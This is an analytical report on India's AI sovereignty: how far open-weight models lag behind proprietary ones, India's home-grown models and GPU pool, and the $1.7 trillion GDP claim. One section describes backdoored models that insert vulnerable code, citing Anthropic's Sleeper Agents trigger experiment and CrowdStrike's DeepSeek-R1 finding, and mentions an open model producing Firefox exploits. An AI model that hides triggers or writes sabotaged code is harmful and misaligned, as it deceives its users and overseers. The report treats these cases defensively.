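On 3 December 2026, the best publicly available model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 points on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which compares models over time on one scale, and the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) converts such scores into time by finding the first day on which a proprietary model reached the open model's score. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 337 points 93 days earlier, so a ministry running Kimi K3.1 Pro in December had a model roughly as capable as the best one available to paying customers at the start of September.

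The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 points. It reached that level 177 days after Claude Fable 5, the proprietary model India lost in the June withdrawal. Less than six months after the withdrawal order, anyone in India could download an American model with the same score. On this measure, at least, a country cut off from one frontier model would lose access to that level of ability for months rather than permanently.

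Other measurements put the gap somewhat higher. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index, and compared the difference in ability to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, possibly because developers can tune models to public questions or because those questions end up in the training data. An Indian department's own files are closer to a private test, so the gap on its work is likely to be larger than the headline figure. Raschka adds that laboratories may reach a given score in private before they release anything.

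None of these results confirms the MeitY official's estimate of 60, 70 or 80%. An index score does not measure a share of ability, so the 92% obtained by dividing 337 by 368 is not comparable to that estimate. The official named no test, and grouped the world's best open models with Indian models, which Raschka's December comparison leaves out. In November another official told Business Standard that some domestic models had reached up to 80% of the capacity of frontier models, again without naming a test.

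A percentage is least useful for judging agents, because small differences build up over a long task. Suppose one model gets each step of a twenty-step task right 99% of the time and another 95%. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the first model finishes the task correctly 82% of the time and the second 36%. For a single-step job, such as translating a letter, an official might not notice which model had done it.

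Ordinary government work includes many short jobs of this type, such as summaries, form letters and first drafts. The best open models are probably good enough for these, although a department should test them in the languages it uses. Lambert's *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) predicts that open models will gain ground in repetitive automation, where cost matters more than small gains in ability.

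Proprietary models still did better on harder professional work in Mozilla's September comparison. Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points on a test of expert knowledge work, so judges would prefer its answer about 63% of the time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% at finding several facts in a million-token text, while DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%. An official using an open model to search a long inquiry record may have to split the record into sections and check more of the answers. Newer models have appeared since, but it is worth testing performance on long documents before a ministry signs a contract.

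### What the lag means for cyber defence

A ministry can usually wait three months for a model that writes better summaries, but in cyber defence an attacker may use that time to find a weakness that the defender's older model misses. The MeitY official's demand for AI that can patch code is therefore the hardest part of the strategy to fulfil with open models alone.

Open models let defenders such as power companies examine their control software without showing the code to a foreign provider or needing permission from Washington. According to the broker Angel One, the government asked Sarvam and BharatGen in July to bring their models up to the level of Anthropic's Mythos for this purpose, on government-run computers, and also planned to deploy open-source models.

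Attackers can download the same weights. On 29 October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* carried a report that GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six Firefox releases. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim. Firefox's developers publish their code, so a fix can become visible before users receive the update that contains it, and attackers can learn from it where the weakness was.

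This attack depends on the delay between publishing a fix and installing it, which a better model in the ministry would not remove. An Indian bank that takes a month to install browser updates is exposed whatever AI it owns. Open models can help it test updates faster, but the bank also needs staff who are allowed to install them the same day. The newest proprietary models are still worth negotiating for as a way to find undiscovered weaknesses.

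### The risks of relying on someone else's weights

Most of the popular open models come from China. Mozilla reports that on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, eight of the ten models that processed the most text in August 2026 had open weights. Seven of those eight were Chinese. Beijing has also made openness part of its diplomacy. Hindustan Times' *Xi's open-source AI pitch* (2026) contrasts Xi Jinping's September offer to the BRICS countries with India's earlier proposal, made at its own AI summit, for a course between Washington and Beijing.

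If India relied on Chinese models, it would depend on Chinese companies for the next version and inherit the choices they made in training. Choosing Amazon Ergo over Kimi K3.1 Pro would avoid that dependence but add about 84 days of lag, by Raschka's count. It would also tie India's supply of new models to American policy. Mozilla notes that Washington debated banning open weights in the summer but decided against it. A ministry can reduce both risks by keeping tested models from more than one country.

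Self-hosting does not remove political influence from a model. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1 by running the weights itself. The model's answers contained serious security flaws 19% of the time when a request for code mentioned no sensitive subject, and 27% of the time when the request said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. An Indian engineer reading the code would see only an ordinary mistake. CrowdStrike did not claim that DeepSeek had planned the increase, and thought it might be a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules.

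A developer could also plant such behaviour deliberately. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), an experiment at Anthropic, Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Engineers cannot find such a trigger by reading the weights, which are billions of unlabelled numbers, and a test will miss it unless the tester happens to use the right words. The Economic Survey's complaint that proprietary models are black boxes therefore applies to open-weight models too, although an open-weight model stays the same after testing.

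The damage a sabotaged model could do depends on what the ministry allows it to do. A model that only summarises files on a sealed server could mislead its reader, but it could not send the files anywhere. An agent that writes code for a payments system could do much more harm. The ministry can limit that harm by having a person approve changes and by checking the code with conventional security tools and a model from a different developer.

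An organisation that has a model's weights can also retrain it to correct known faults. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a retrained version of DeepSeek-R1 that answered questions on subjects censored in China. It could do this because it had the weights and a permissive licence, whereas a customer of a proprietary model would have had to ask the developer. Retraining is less help against a hidden trigger, because the engineers do not know what to correct.

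The ministry is also responsible for updates. When researchers find a new jailbreak in a proprietary service, the developer can fix it for every customer at once. With a downloaded model, the ministry's own staff have to replace the model or add a filter, and they also have to fix security flaws in the software that runs it. The model has no information about events after its training, though staff can partly make up for this by giving it current documents. Gupta and colleagues propose long-term funding to maintain valuable open models and datasets, and want MeitY's quality-certification body to cover AI systems. Both would help a small department that can afford a server but has no staff to maintain it.

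### The prediction that open models will plateau

In May 2026 Amit Shukla, a joint secretary in the foreign ministry's cyber diplomacy division, predicted that open-source models would "plateau very soon", ThePrint's *Indian AI firms staring at a structural trap* (2026) reported. Speaking in a personal capacity at a New Delhi conference, he argued that companies would not keep spending billions of dollars on models only to give them away, and that Indian firms that had built on those models would be left stranded.

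The forecast did not hold over the following seven months. Companies released several large open-weight models, and two came closer to the frontier than DeepSeek-R1 had in January 2025. The table gives Raschka's figures for the lag on the day the weights became public.

| Open-weight model | Weights public | Days behind the proprietary frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
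| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 |

The lag between open and closed models has gone up and down without a clear trend, but open models that stay a steady distance behind a fast-moving frontier are still improving quickly. They also improved quickly in earlier years. On a composite of tests from the period, SemiAnalysis scored Llama 2 at 39.9 against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3 had 94.1 against GPT-4o's 95.5. Interconnects calls this "perpetual catch-up", in which open models keep improving while the best closed models move on to more valuable tasks.

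Seven months is a short test, and Shukla's economic argument could still prove right. In August, Mozilla recorded the first rise in an open model's list price, when DeepSeek raised its charge for output to between 2.3 and 4.6 times the old price. Bloomberg reported that Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November without releasing the weights. Alibaba had also kept Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max closed while publishing smaller Qwen models, which makes the launch weaker evidence of a retreat from open models. It does show that a company can release most of its models and still keep the best one for paying customers.

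Companies have commercial reasons to publish weights. Amazon rents out the computers that customers use to run models, Nvidia sells the chips, and a Chinese developer with few foreign customers can gain users quickly by giving its model away. These reasons can weaken if a company starts to earn more by selling access. Interconnects also argues that the long-term future of open models depends more on economics than on technical ability. A better sign that Shukla was right would be a year in which the leading Chinese developers all kept their best weights private, or a lag that grew well beyond six months and stayed there.

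Many Indian companies would feel the effects. Mittal cites a survey by the Competition Commission of India, the country's antitrust regulator, which found that 76% of startups build their applications on open-source technologies. She does not give the sample size. "Technologies" can also include programming tools and databases that a startup would use even if its AI came from OpenAI. The figure therefore shows that open-source technology is common among the startups surveyed, but not that 76% of Indian startups run open-weight models or could manage without a foreign API. In Mozilla's international survey, half the developers used both open and closed models.

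If new releases stopped, a startup that had downloaded its model would keep a working product, but the model would fall further behind the frontier. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Twenty-nine days later, no newer open model had overtaken it, and it was 93 days behind.

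## The models and computing power India has

By December 2026 several Indian teams had built language models with support from the IndiaAI Mission. The largest model, from the Bengaluru company Sarvam, has 105 billion weights and fits on a single graphics card when compressed. Its first version scored well below foreign open-weight models of similar size in an independent test. The Mission also rents out more than 38,000 chips, nearly all of them American designs, at subsidised prices.

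### The twelve teams

The Mission invited proposals for foundation models in January 2025 and had received 506 by April, according to a white paper by Jain and Thakur, policy staff in the office of the government's Principal Scientific Adviser. Foundation models are large models trained on broad data that other developers can adapt to many tasks. The government picked four teams first and eight more in September 2025. The Press Information Bureau's *Democratising AI in India* (2026) lists the twelve, which include Sarvam, Soket, ZenteiQ and Fractal, as well as a laboratory of the IT company Tech Mahindra and BharatGen, a group led by the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay.

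The table covers the main text models these teams have released. "Not given" means that the launch announcement left the detail out.

| Model | Weights | Indian languages | Starting point | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 30B | 32 billion | 10 | From scratch | Apache 2.0, weights public |
| Sarvam 105B | 106 billion | 10 to 22 | From scratch | Apache 2.0, weights public |
| BharatGen Param-1 | 2.9 billion | Hindi | From scratch | Non-commercial, weights public |
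| Chariot-1 | 10.7 billion, 1.7 billion and 745 million | 10 | From scratch | Not given |
| Soket EKA-1 | Not given | 22 | Not given | "Open", no licence named |
| ZenteiQ Dhīr | 2 billion and 5 billion | Not given | Not given | Not given |

A team can train a model from scratch, starting with random weights and choosing all the training data, or fine-tune one by continuing to train somebody else's finished weights on its own data. Fine-tuning is much cheaper. Fractal built its 14-billion-weight Fathom-R1 in 2025 on a model that combined work by DeepSeek and Alibaba, and put the cost of the extra training at $499. Sarvam also began with fine-tuning, and its May 2025 model, Sarvam-M, was based on the French model Mistral Small, according to Build Fast with AI.

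A team can train a model from scratch using methods that others invented. Sarvam AI, for example, handles long texts with multi-head latent attention, a method DeepSeek published in 2024. India depends on foreign research here, but no government can withdraw a method that has already been published.

### Sarvam's results

Sarvam launched its 30B and 105B models in February 2026. It trained the 30B model on 16 trillion tokens and the 105B model on 12 trillion, according to daily.dev's summary of the company's own account. The training data included code, web pages, mathematics and text in ten major Indian languages. Sarvam then trained both models on selected questions and answers, some from open datasets and some written by other models. It finished with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well.

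Sarvam claims strong performance in 22 Indian languages on the download page for a compressed version of its model, but in its developer guide it promises only the ten most widely spoken, plus English. A department that needs Santali or Bodo should test the model before relying on the claim of 22.

The best outside evidence comes from Artificial Analysis (2026), which tested both models on its Intelligence Index in April. The index combines scores from many tests, and its scale differs from that of the Progress Index used earlier to compare open and closed models.

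| Model | Size class | Score, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B (OpenAI) | About 100 billion | 33 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash (Zhipu) | About 30 billion | 30 |
| Mistral Small 4 | About 100 billion | 27 |
| GLM-4.5-Air (Zhipu) | About 100 billion | 23 |
| Sarvam 105B | About 100 billion | 18 |
| Sarvam 30B | About 30 billion | 12 |

OpenAI had released gpt-oss-120B eight months before the test, so Sarvam's model trailed an older free model that any Indian ministry could have downloaded. It also scored below a Chinese model less than a third of its size. Particle News reports that, by Sarvam's own, more favourable figures, the 105B model competed with gpt-oss-120B and beat DeepSeek-R1 on a test of customer-service agents, while lagging on one of software repair. Both sets of results can be correct, since developers tend to report the tests that suit their models. The independent index is the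 better guide for a buyer who wants general ability, but it offers little evidence about performance in Indian languages, where Sarvam put much of its effort.

On 22 November Sarvam released an upgrade, Sarvam-105B-1711. It uses about 10.3 billion of its weights for each token, as 葉 reported in *印度 Sarvam AI 發表升級版開源模型 單張顯卡即可運行* (2026). The average score on eight tests of conversational agents rose from 42.6 to 73.9, and the score for Indian languages from 30.1 to 79.1. Sarvam ran these tests itself, and warned on the model's download page that they were not audits of real work in banks, call centres or government offices. According to Kanchwala, in *India’s Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model*, Sarvam says the new version performs as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheaper models. A gain of that size in nine months is impressive even on a developer's own tests. Artificial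 Analysis' April scores predate the version that Sarvam now sells.

A small department may care more about the hardware requirement than the scores. One of the two available versions takes up 65 GB and runs on a single Nvidia workstation card with 96 GB of memory. That leaves about 31 GB for working memory, which is enough for a small office but probably not for a whole ministry.

Sarvam also sells access through an API, at an introductory price of ₹10 per million input tokens and ₹25 per million output tokens. Summarising a forty-page file of 30,000 tokens in 1,000 tokens would cost about a third of a rupee, so cost is no reason for an official to paste the file into a free foreign chatbot instead.

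Sarvam has meanwhile begun hosting other developers' models, some of them foreign, on a paid service called Token Factory. Critics objected that the company was drifting away from building Indian models. Pratyush Kumar, a co-founder, replied that the two businesses do not conflict. There is a reasonable case for his view, since hosting can bring in money for training and lets an Indian bank use a strong foreign open-weight model run by an Indian company. Kanchwala reported in *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model* that Sarvam has also announced a model with more than a trillion weights.

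### BharatGen's larger grant

BharatGen has received the most money. In September 2025 the Mission awarded it ₹988.6 crore, which Krishnan described as a year's funding for models of around a trillion weights, according to The Tribune.

The text models BharatGen had launched by February 2026 were far smaller. Agarwal (2025) noted in *IndiaAI Mission grants Rs 1,500 cr boost* that Param-1 has 2.9 billion weights and handles Hindi and English. Param2, launched at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, has 17 billion weights and covers 22 Indian languages. BharatGen has also released models for speech recognition, speech generation and reading Indian documents, and a version of Param specialised in Ayurveda, the traditional Indian system of medicine.

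The Department of Science and Technology's *Launch of BharatGen* promised models as a "public good", built on Indian data and an open-source platform. BharatGen's Param-1 model only partly meets that promise. Anyone can download the weights, but the licence rules out commercial use, so a startup can study the model but not build a product on it. Sarvam, a private company, gave Indian businesses more freedom by using the Apache licence, which allows commercial use.

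Tech Observer's *IndiaAI Mission launches four sovereign AI models for Indian languages* reported that models from BharatGen, Sarvam, Gnani and Soket outperformed global rivals on Indian-language tests. This is plausible, because foreign developers have put less effort into these languages. But the claim is about language ability, and a model that writes excellent Marathi can still make mistakes in a contract.

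### Chariot-1

Many foreign readers learned of Chariot-1 from Lan (2026), *Can India shake off the label of being ‘shorted by AI’?*, an opinion piece in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The models are real. Krishnan launched them in New Delhi on 25 November, and India's IT ministry, MeitY, issued a statement the next day. The news agency IANS based its report, *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026), on that statement.

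MeitY counts the developer, Chariot Artificial Intelligence, among the first four teams the Mission selected. However, the four selected in 2025 were Sarvam, Soket, Gnani and Gan AI, and Faisal (2026) writes in *India Unveils Chariot-1, Its First Homegrown Foundation Models for 11 Languages* that Parth Sarthi and Suvrat Bhooshan founded Chariot in 2026. Chariot is probably Gan AI's successor, since Bhooshan also founded Gan AI. Faisal's headline is wrong to call the Chariot-1 models India's first, since Sarvam and BharatGen had both launched home-grown models nine months earlier.

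The largest of the three text models has 10.7 billion weights and uses about 4 billion of them for each token. The smallest has 745 million and would fit on a cheap phone. A companion model reads text aloud in English and ten Indian languages, and the same design can turn speech into text.

Chariot's most interesting work is on its tokeniser, the software that splits text into tokens. A tokeniser built mostly on English may keep "government" whole but break the Tamil word for it into several fragments. A Tamil speaker therefore pays more for the same question, waits longer and sooner reaches the limit on how much text the model can process at once. Indian scripts make this worse because each writes the same sound with a different character. "Ka" is क in Hindi, ক in Bengali and க in Tamil, and an ordinary tokeniser treats these as unrelated.

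Chariot's method, IndicShift, maps 1,012 characters from 12 scripts onto 350 shared letters, so what a model learns from a Hindi word can help it with a related Bengali one. The company reports that IndicShift uses up to 2.5 times fewer tokens on Indian text than OpenAI's GPT tokeniser, so a document that took 1,000 tokens could take as few as 400. It also reports a gain of 5 to 8% on Indian languages for the same amount of computing, with no loss in English or code.

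The size of the advantage depends on which OpenAI tokeniser Chariot used for comparison. The one OpenAI introduced in 2024 needed 2.9 times fewer tokens than its predecessor for the company's sample of Hindi. A gain of 2.5 times would therefore be unremarkable over the old tokeniser but a real advance over the new one.

Two further methods speed up training. The company trains all three sizes in a single run, which is 62% faster than training them separately. It also divides the vocabulary into 11 groups and scores only the tokens in the relevant group at each step, which Chariot says saves 38%.

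The published test results all measure speech, so a ministry can't use them to judge whether Chariot-1 can summarise a tender. The model that reads aloud scored over 97% on a pronunciation benchmark, according to Webindia123's *AI regulation papers in final stages, to be released shortly* (2026). The benchmark has 1,029 sentences containing items such as numbers and abbreviations, which a reader has to expand into words. Odisha Diary's *Homegrown AI lab Chariot’s new speech model outperforms Google* (2026) reported Chariot's October announcement that, in the ten most spoken Indian languages, its speech recogniser was more accurate than systems from Google, ElevenLabs and every other rival it tested. These abilities are useful in a country where many people would rather speak to a service than type.

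MeitY described IndicShift as open-source but specified no licence for the models themselves. Until Chariot publishes both a licence and the weights, a department cannot assume it can keep running Chariot-1 if the company changes its terms.

### Why the government wants Indian foundation models

Jain and Thakur make the fullest case for building these models, in a paper that the Principal Scientific Adviser's office says is not formal policy. They argue that if a bank's chatbot, a crop adviser and a school tutor all use the same foreign foundation model, a bias in that model reaches all three. Developers abroad train on data that represents Indian languages and cultures poorly, and Indian users cannot inspect or change those developers' choices. They conclude that India should train its own models on more varied data and govern them under its own rules.

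The last step of the argument is weak. A shared Indian model would spread its own mistakes just as widely, and a model trained on web text in Bengaluru could treat a small tribal language no better than a model trained in California. Indian ownership does not bring transparency unless the developer publishes its training data, and Sarvam has released only weights. Fine-tuning a foreign open-weight model on good Indian data could also meet several of the authors' aims at a fraction of the cost.

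Chariot's work on tokens is a better argument for training models from scratch. A developer fixes the tokeniser before training begins, and the model learns all its weights in terms of those tokens. Anyone who fine-tunes a foreign model inherits its tokeniser, and replacing it means retraining much of the model. If Indian scripts need a different way of splitting text, someone has to train at least some models from scratch. Doing so also teaches engineers how to do it again if foreign companies stop releasing weights, though this benefit is harder to measure.

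### Whether small models can do 90% of the work

Vaishnaw has argued that small models can serve more than 90% of uses. At Davos in January 2026, he said that models of 20 to 50 billion weights could do about 95% of the work.

Cost is the main reason for favouring small models, which need less hardware and electricity. A department can also train one for a single job, such as sorting crop-insurance claims. Jain and Thakur recommend small models for farming, health, education and small businesses, with developers building them from larger models. The smallest can run without a connection. ZenteiQ built its Dhīr models to work offline on phones, according to IANS's *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models* (2026). A health worker in a village with no signal could use one to look up a treatment guideline without a patient's details leaving the phone.

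The 90% figure is a minister's estimate, and its meaning depends heavily on what counts as "small". Vaishnaw's 50 billion weights are 25 times as many as Dhīr's 2 billion, so evidence that a model with 50 billion weights can do a job doesn't show that one with 2 billion can.

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), by Belcak and colleagues, most of them at Nvidia, comes closest to testing Vaishnaw's claim. It estimates that specialised small models, roughly those under 10 billion weights, could reliably handle 40%, 60% and 70% of the requests that three open-source agents send to a large model. These figures are judgements based on how the agents work, not measurements. Models have improved a great deal since then, and Vaishnaw's size limit is higher, so his figure of 90% could be closer to the truth by now. Even so, the paper's estimates all fall short of 90%, although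 it argues in favour of small models.

The way people use chatbots gives some support to the case for small models. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji and colleagues found that nearly 80% of conversations were for practical advice, looking things up or writing. A small model can rewrite a letter well. It is worse at recalling facts, because it has fewer weights in which to store them, but supplying the relevant documents helps.

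April's test scores also support his case, though they are awkward for Indian developers. GLM-4.7-Flash, with about 30 billion weights, beat models more than three times its size, so a small model can evidently be very capable if it is trained well. Sarvam's 30B scored less than half as high as GLM-4.7-Flash on that index.

If his 90% figure is right and a large model costs ten times as much per request as a small one, a bank that sends nine in ten requests to the small model spends an average of 1.9 units per request instead of 10, a saving of 81%. Small models are therefore a sensible default, but the remaining tenth can still include the requests the bank cares about most, such as searching its payment software for a flaw that criminals could exploit. The bank also needs a reliable way to tell which requests are hard, because a small model often gives a wrong answer as fluently as a right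 one.

### The shared GPUs

Private companies own the chips in the Mission's shared pool. The government selects cloud providers by tender, and researchers, startups and public bodies apply through an online portal for time on the providers' machines. The Mission pays the provider up to 40% of the cost, and the user pays the rest. Jain and Thakur put the budget for computing at ₹4,563 crore over five years, or 44% of the Mission's total budget.

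By December 2025 the pool held more than 38,000 GPUs, available at ₹65 an hour. The Press Information Bureau calls this nearly a third of the average cost worldwide, which implies a world price of around ₹195. If users pay ₹65 after the full 40% subsidy, the providers charge about ₹108, so most of the difference comes from low bids or from cheaper chips in the mix. The pool also has 1,050 TPUs, which are Google's AI chips.

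To see what ₹65 an hour buys, take Sarvam's larger model. A common rule puts the arithmetic needed for the main phase of training at six operations per active weight per token:

6 × 10 billion × 12 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

An Nvidia H100 working at 40% of its peak manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the job needs roughly 500,000 GPU-hours. At the subsidised price, that costs ₹3.25 crore. The 4,096 H100s that the Mission allotted to Sarvam could do it in about five days. Failed runs, experiments, data and salaries cost far more than this final run, but one model of this size is still well within India's means. Frontier models take much more computation. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023, which is nearly thirty times as many.

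BharatGen's ₹988.6 crore would buy about 150 million hours at the same price, enough for about 300 such runs. A lack of money for chips is therefore unlikely to be the main reason its early models were small. Good training data in 22 languages and people who have trained very large models are harder to get.

Jain and Thakur also list who had joined the scheme by January 2026.

| Type of user | Number |
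|---|---|
| Researchers and academic institutions | 114 |
| Government entities | 58 |
| Startups and small businesses | 47 |
| Early-stage startups | 36 |
| Students | 32 |
| Early-stage researchers | 10 |
| IndiaAI fellows | 8 |

That makes 305 users, or one for every 125 GPUs. They treat the list as a sign that the scheme reaches both established institutions and newcomers, which it does. But the count doesn't show how many hours each user had, and a student testing a small model may need one GPU for an afternoon.

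### What Vaishnaw added in October

On 8 October Vaishnaw announced 10,000 more GPUs, equal to about a quarter of the pool in December 2025, with guaranteed use for up to five years. He also promised work on Indian chips for inference and a panel of companies and startups that could bid for government AI projects.

The guarantee appears to commit the state to paying for capacity over that period. A cloud company would value this highly, because GPUs lose much of their worth within a few years and a company that buys thousands of them without customers can lose a lot of money. The guarantee would move that risk to the taxpayer. Paying for 10,000 GPUs around the clock for five years, at ₹65 an hour each, would come to about ₹2,850 crore, more than half of the Mission's original computing budget. The state would owe the money even if the machines were idle.

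The panel could keep those machines in use, because a startup that wins a contract to answer pensioners' questions in Odia needs computing power every day. Training a single model takes a lot of computing power, but only for a few weeks, after which the startup needs very little.

Inference chips, which only run finished models, are a sensible place for a newcomer to start. They can be simpler than training chips, particularly if the models are small. Training a large model requires linking thousands of chips for weeks, and Nvidia's networking and software for this are very hard to match. India's most advanced planned plant, the Tata group's at Dholera in Gujarat, is meant for circuits of 28 nanometres and larger, several generations behind those in current AI chips. For now, a foreign manufacturer such as Taiwan's TSMC would have to make any competitive Indian-designed chip.

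### Idle capacity

On 27 October, nineteen days after the speech, the American research firm Rhodium Group published a study questioning whether India needs more chips. In *Hyperscaler Heaven?*, Ankit Tiwari and Reva Goujon conclude that India's computing capacity is "severely underutilized at home", even at subsidised rates. They say Indian companies and public bodies do not yet use enough AI to fill this capacity, so India's new data centres will mostly serve foreign cloud companies and their customers.

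Investors committed more than $300 billion to those data centres in a year, and Tiwari and Goujon expect operating capacity to at least triple within three years. A 20-year tax holiday, state concessions on land and power, and low building costs attract investors. Among the major places to build, only Shanghai is cheaper than Mumbai. Electricity supply is weaker than it looks. India wasted 11% of its solar generation in the second quarter of 2026 because the grid could not carry it, and data centres also need power at night.

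A February backgrounder from the government's Press Information Bureau, by contrast, presents limited access to computing power as the barrier that has kept AI development in a few large institutions, and measures progress by the number of chips available. Both accounts could be partly right. A team that wants to train a large model needs thousands of identical GPUs wired together in one building, and may have to wait for them while smaller groups of chips elsewhere stand idle. Elon Musk's xAI had about 200,000 GPUs at a single site in Memphis in 2025, five times India's entire shared pool.

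If Rhodium Group is right about demand, a few services that millions of people use daily will do more for Indian AI than the next 10,000 GPUs. Training uses computing power in bursts, and only applications with many users keep a data centre busy around the clock. Tiwari and Goujon think the government designed some of its data localisation measures partly to create this demand, and they warn that the measures could cause friction with the United States.

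They also predict that Chinese developers short of chips will want to rent India's spare capacity while American rules allow it. The US has since tightened those rules. A rule in force since 19 November requires a US licence for advanced chips going into data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An Indian data centre with idle machines may now have to turn away Chinese customers.

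### Where American companies come in

Sarvam 105B is about as Indian as any large model in 2026, but most of it still depends on American technology. Sarvam trained it on GPUs supplied through the Mission, in data centres run by the Indian company Yotta and with technical help from Nvidia, according to Particle News. Sarvam compressed the weights with Nvidia's software. The 65 GB version that fits on one card uses a number format that Nvidia developed for its newest chips, so a department with other hardware would have to convert the larger version itself. Sarvam distributes the weights through Hugging Face, an American company, but this dependence matters little because the Mission's own repository, AIKosh, also carries the model.

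Bhashini, the government's translation platform, has moved entirely from foreign to Indian cloud and GPU infrastructure, according to NeGD, MeitY's e-governance division. The chips still come from abroad because India does not mass-produce advanced ones.

Foreign money is also paying for some of the hardware. The United Arab Emirates is funding India's first national AI supercomputer, which uses American chips and complies with India's data rules, according to an American think tank that Lan cites. Lan works at a Chinese government think tank and has an interest in making India look dependent. Google is building a $15 billion commercial data centre site in Visakhapatnam, and Amazon is spending $8.3 billion on data centres in Maharashtra.

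Tiwari and Goujon slightly overstate their case when they argue that a country in this position cannot be neutral between Washington and Beijing. An Indian ministry can run a Chinese open-weight model on American chips in a Yotta data centre without taking orders from either government, at least until it has to replace the chips.

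## Where the $1.7 trillion projection comes from

The $1.7 trillion is the difference between two forecasts of India's GDP in 2035, one at its current growth rate and one at the government's target rate. The study behind the number attributes only 65 to 85% of that difference, about $1.1 to $1.4 trillion, to AI. Even that amount depends on companies adopting AI quickly and on displaced workers finding new work.

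### How a growth gap became a claim about AI

The $1.7 trillion projection was a year old when it circulated around the time of the October 2026 announcement. Neither Vaishnaw nor Krishnan appears to have been quoted using it that month.

The familiar wording comes from the Press Information Bureau (PIB), the government's press office. Its background note of 12 October 2025, *Transforming India with AI* (2025), lists as a key takeaway that "AI could add $1.7 trillion to India's economy by 2035". The note gives no method, but NITI Aayog's study is among its references. The same day, IANS described the figure as the government's own estimate in a story that Lokmat Times published as *AI could add $1.7 trillion to India’s economy by 2035* (2025). PIB repeated the sentence in a year-end note on 30 December.

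The $1.7 trillion projection originates in *AI for Viksit Bharat*, a report that NITI Aayog, the Indian government's think tank, prepared with the consultancy McKinsey and launched on 15 September 2025. "Viksit Bharat" means "developed India", the government's goal for 2047. Page 10 gives India's GDP in 2035 as $6.6 trillion if the economy keeps growing at 5.7% a year and $8.3 trillion if it grows at 8%, "representing an incremental $1.7T compared with the current growth path". The same page lists three channels through which AI could close part of that gap.

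| Channel | Share of the gap | Share in dollars | Estimate in the detailed chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider use of AI across industries | 30–35% | $510–595 billion | $500–600 billion |
| AI in research and development | At least 20–30% | $340–510 billion | $280–475 billion |
| New kinds of technology services | 15–20% | $255–340 billion | Left to a separate publication |
| All three AI channels | 65–85% | $1.1–1.4 trillion | |
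| Everything other than AI | 15–35% | $255–595 billion | |

The press office therefore credited AI with the whole gap, including at least $255 billion that must come from other sources. The study itself contains a smaller inconsistency, because its low estimate for research and development, $280 billion, is 16% of the gap, while page 10 gives a minimum of 20%.

The error appeared in the press before it appeared in the government's note. Entrepreneur India's *AI Could Add up to USD 1.7 Trillion to India’s Economy* (2025) made it the day after the launch. Other outlets took different numbers from the same study. Zee Business' *India to take techno-legal path on AI, prioritise innovation over regulation* correctly gave $1.7 trillion as the gap and $1 to $1.4 trillion as AI's contribution. AI Spectrum India led with the $500–600 billion from wider use alone, while Outlook Business included the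 research channel, for a total of $780 billion to $1.075 trillion.

IANS's *AI could add $1.9 trillion to Indian economy by 2035* gave the highest figure. That figure probably comes from a passage on 18 fast-growing industries, which NITI Aayog expects to add $1.4 to $1.9 trillion to GDP. AI is not the main source of growth in eight of those industries.

A coincidence may have contributed to the mistake. The study also cites an estimate that AI will add $17 to $26 trillion to the world economy over a decade, and suggests that India could capture 10 to 15% of it. Ten per cent of $17 trillion is $1.7 trillion, but 15% of $26 trillion is $3.9 trillion, more than twice the gap. India produces only about 4% of world output, so to capture even 10% it would have to gain far more from AI than its size suggests.

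### The arithmetic of the gap

GDP is the value of everything an economy produces in a year. Anyone can check the study's two forecasts by starting with an economy of $3.8 trillion in 2025 and compounding for ten years:

3.8 × 1.057¹⁰ = 6.6

3.8 × 1.08¹⁰ = 8.2

The gap is $1.6 trillion. NITI Aayog starts from $3.6 trillion in 2024, which grows to $6.6 trillion or $8.4 trillion by 2035, depending on the growth rate. Its published figure of $8.3 trillion lies between the two results, so the arithmetic is sound.

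India's gain from the faster of the two growth paths could be correctly reported as $1.6 trillion, $7.3 trillion or 2.3 percentage points. Starting from a GDP of $3.8 trillion, the faster path is ahead by $87 billion in 2026, $570 billion in 2030 and $1.6 trillion in 2035. The $1.6 trillion is the difference in GDP in 2035 alone, while the extra output over all ten years adds up to $7.3 trillion. Annual growth would be 2.3 percentage points higher on the faster path.

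In its chapter on cars, NITI Aayog distinguishes annual amounts from cumulative totals. It expects AI-assisted design to bring Indian makers of car parts $25 to $30 billion in total by 2035, and $4 to $6 billion in 2035 itself.

The gap also depends on the growth rate assumed for the slower path, which is 5.7%. When the study came out, India's official growth rate for the previous financial year was 6.5% after inflation. If India kept that up without any further help from AI, GDP would reach $7.1 trillion in 2035, and the gap to the 8% path would shrink by about a third, from $1.6 trillion to $1.1 trillion.

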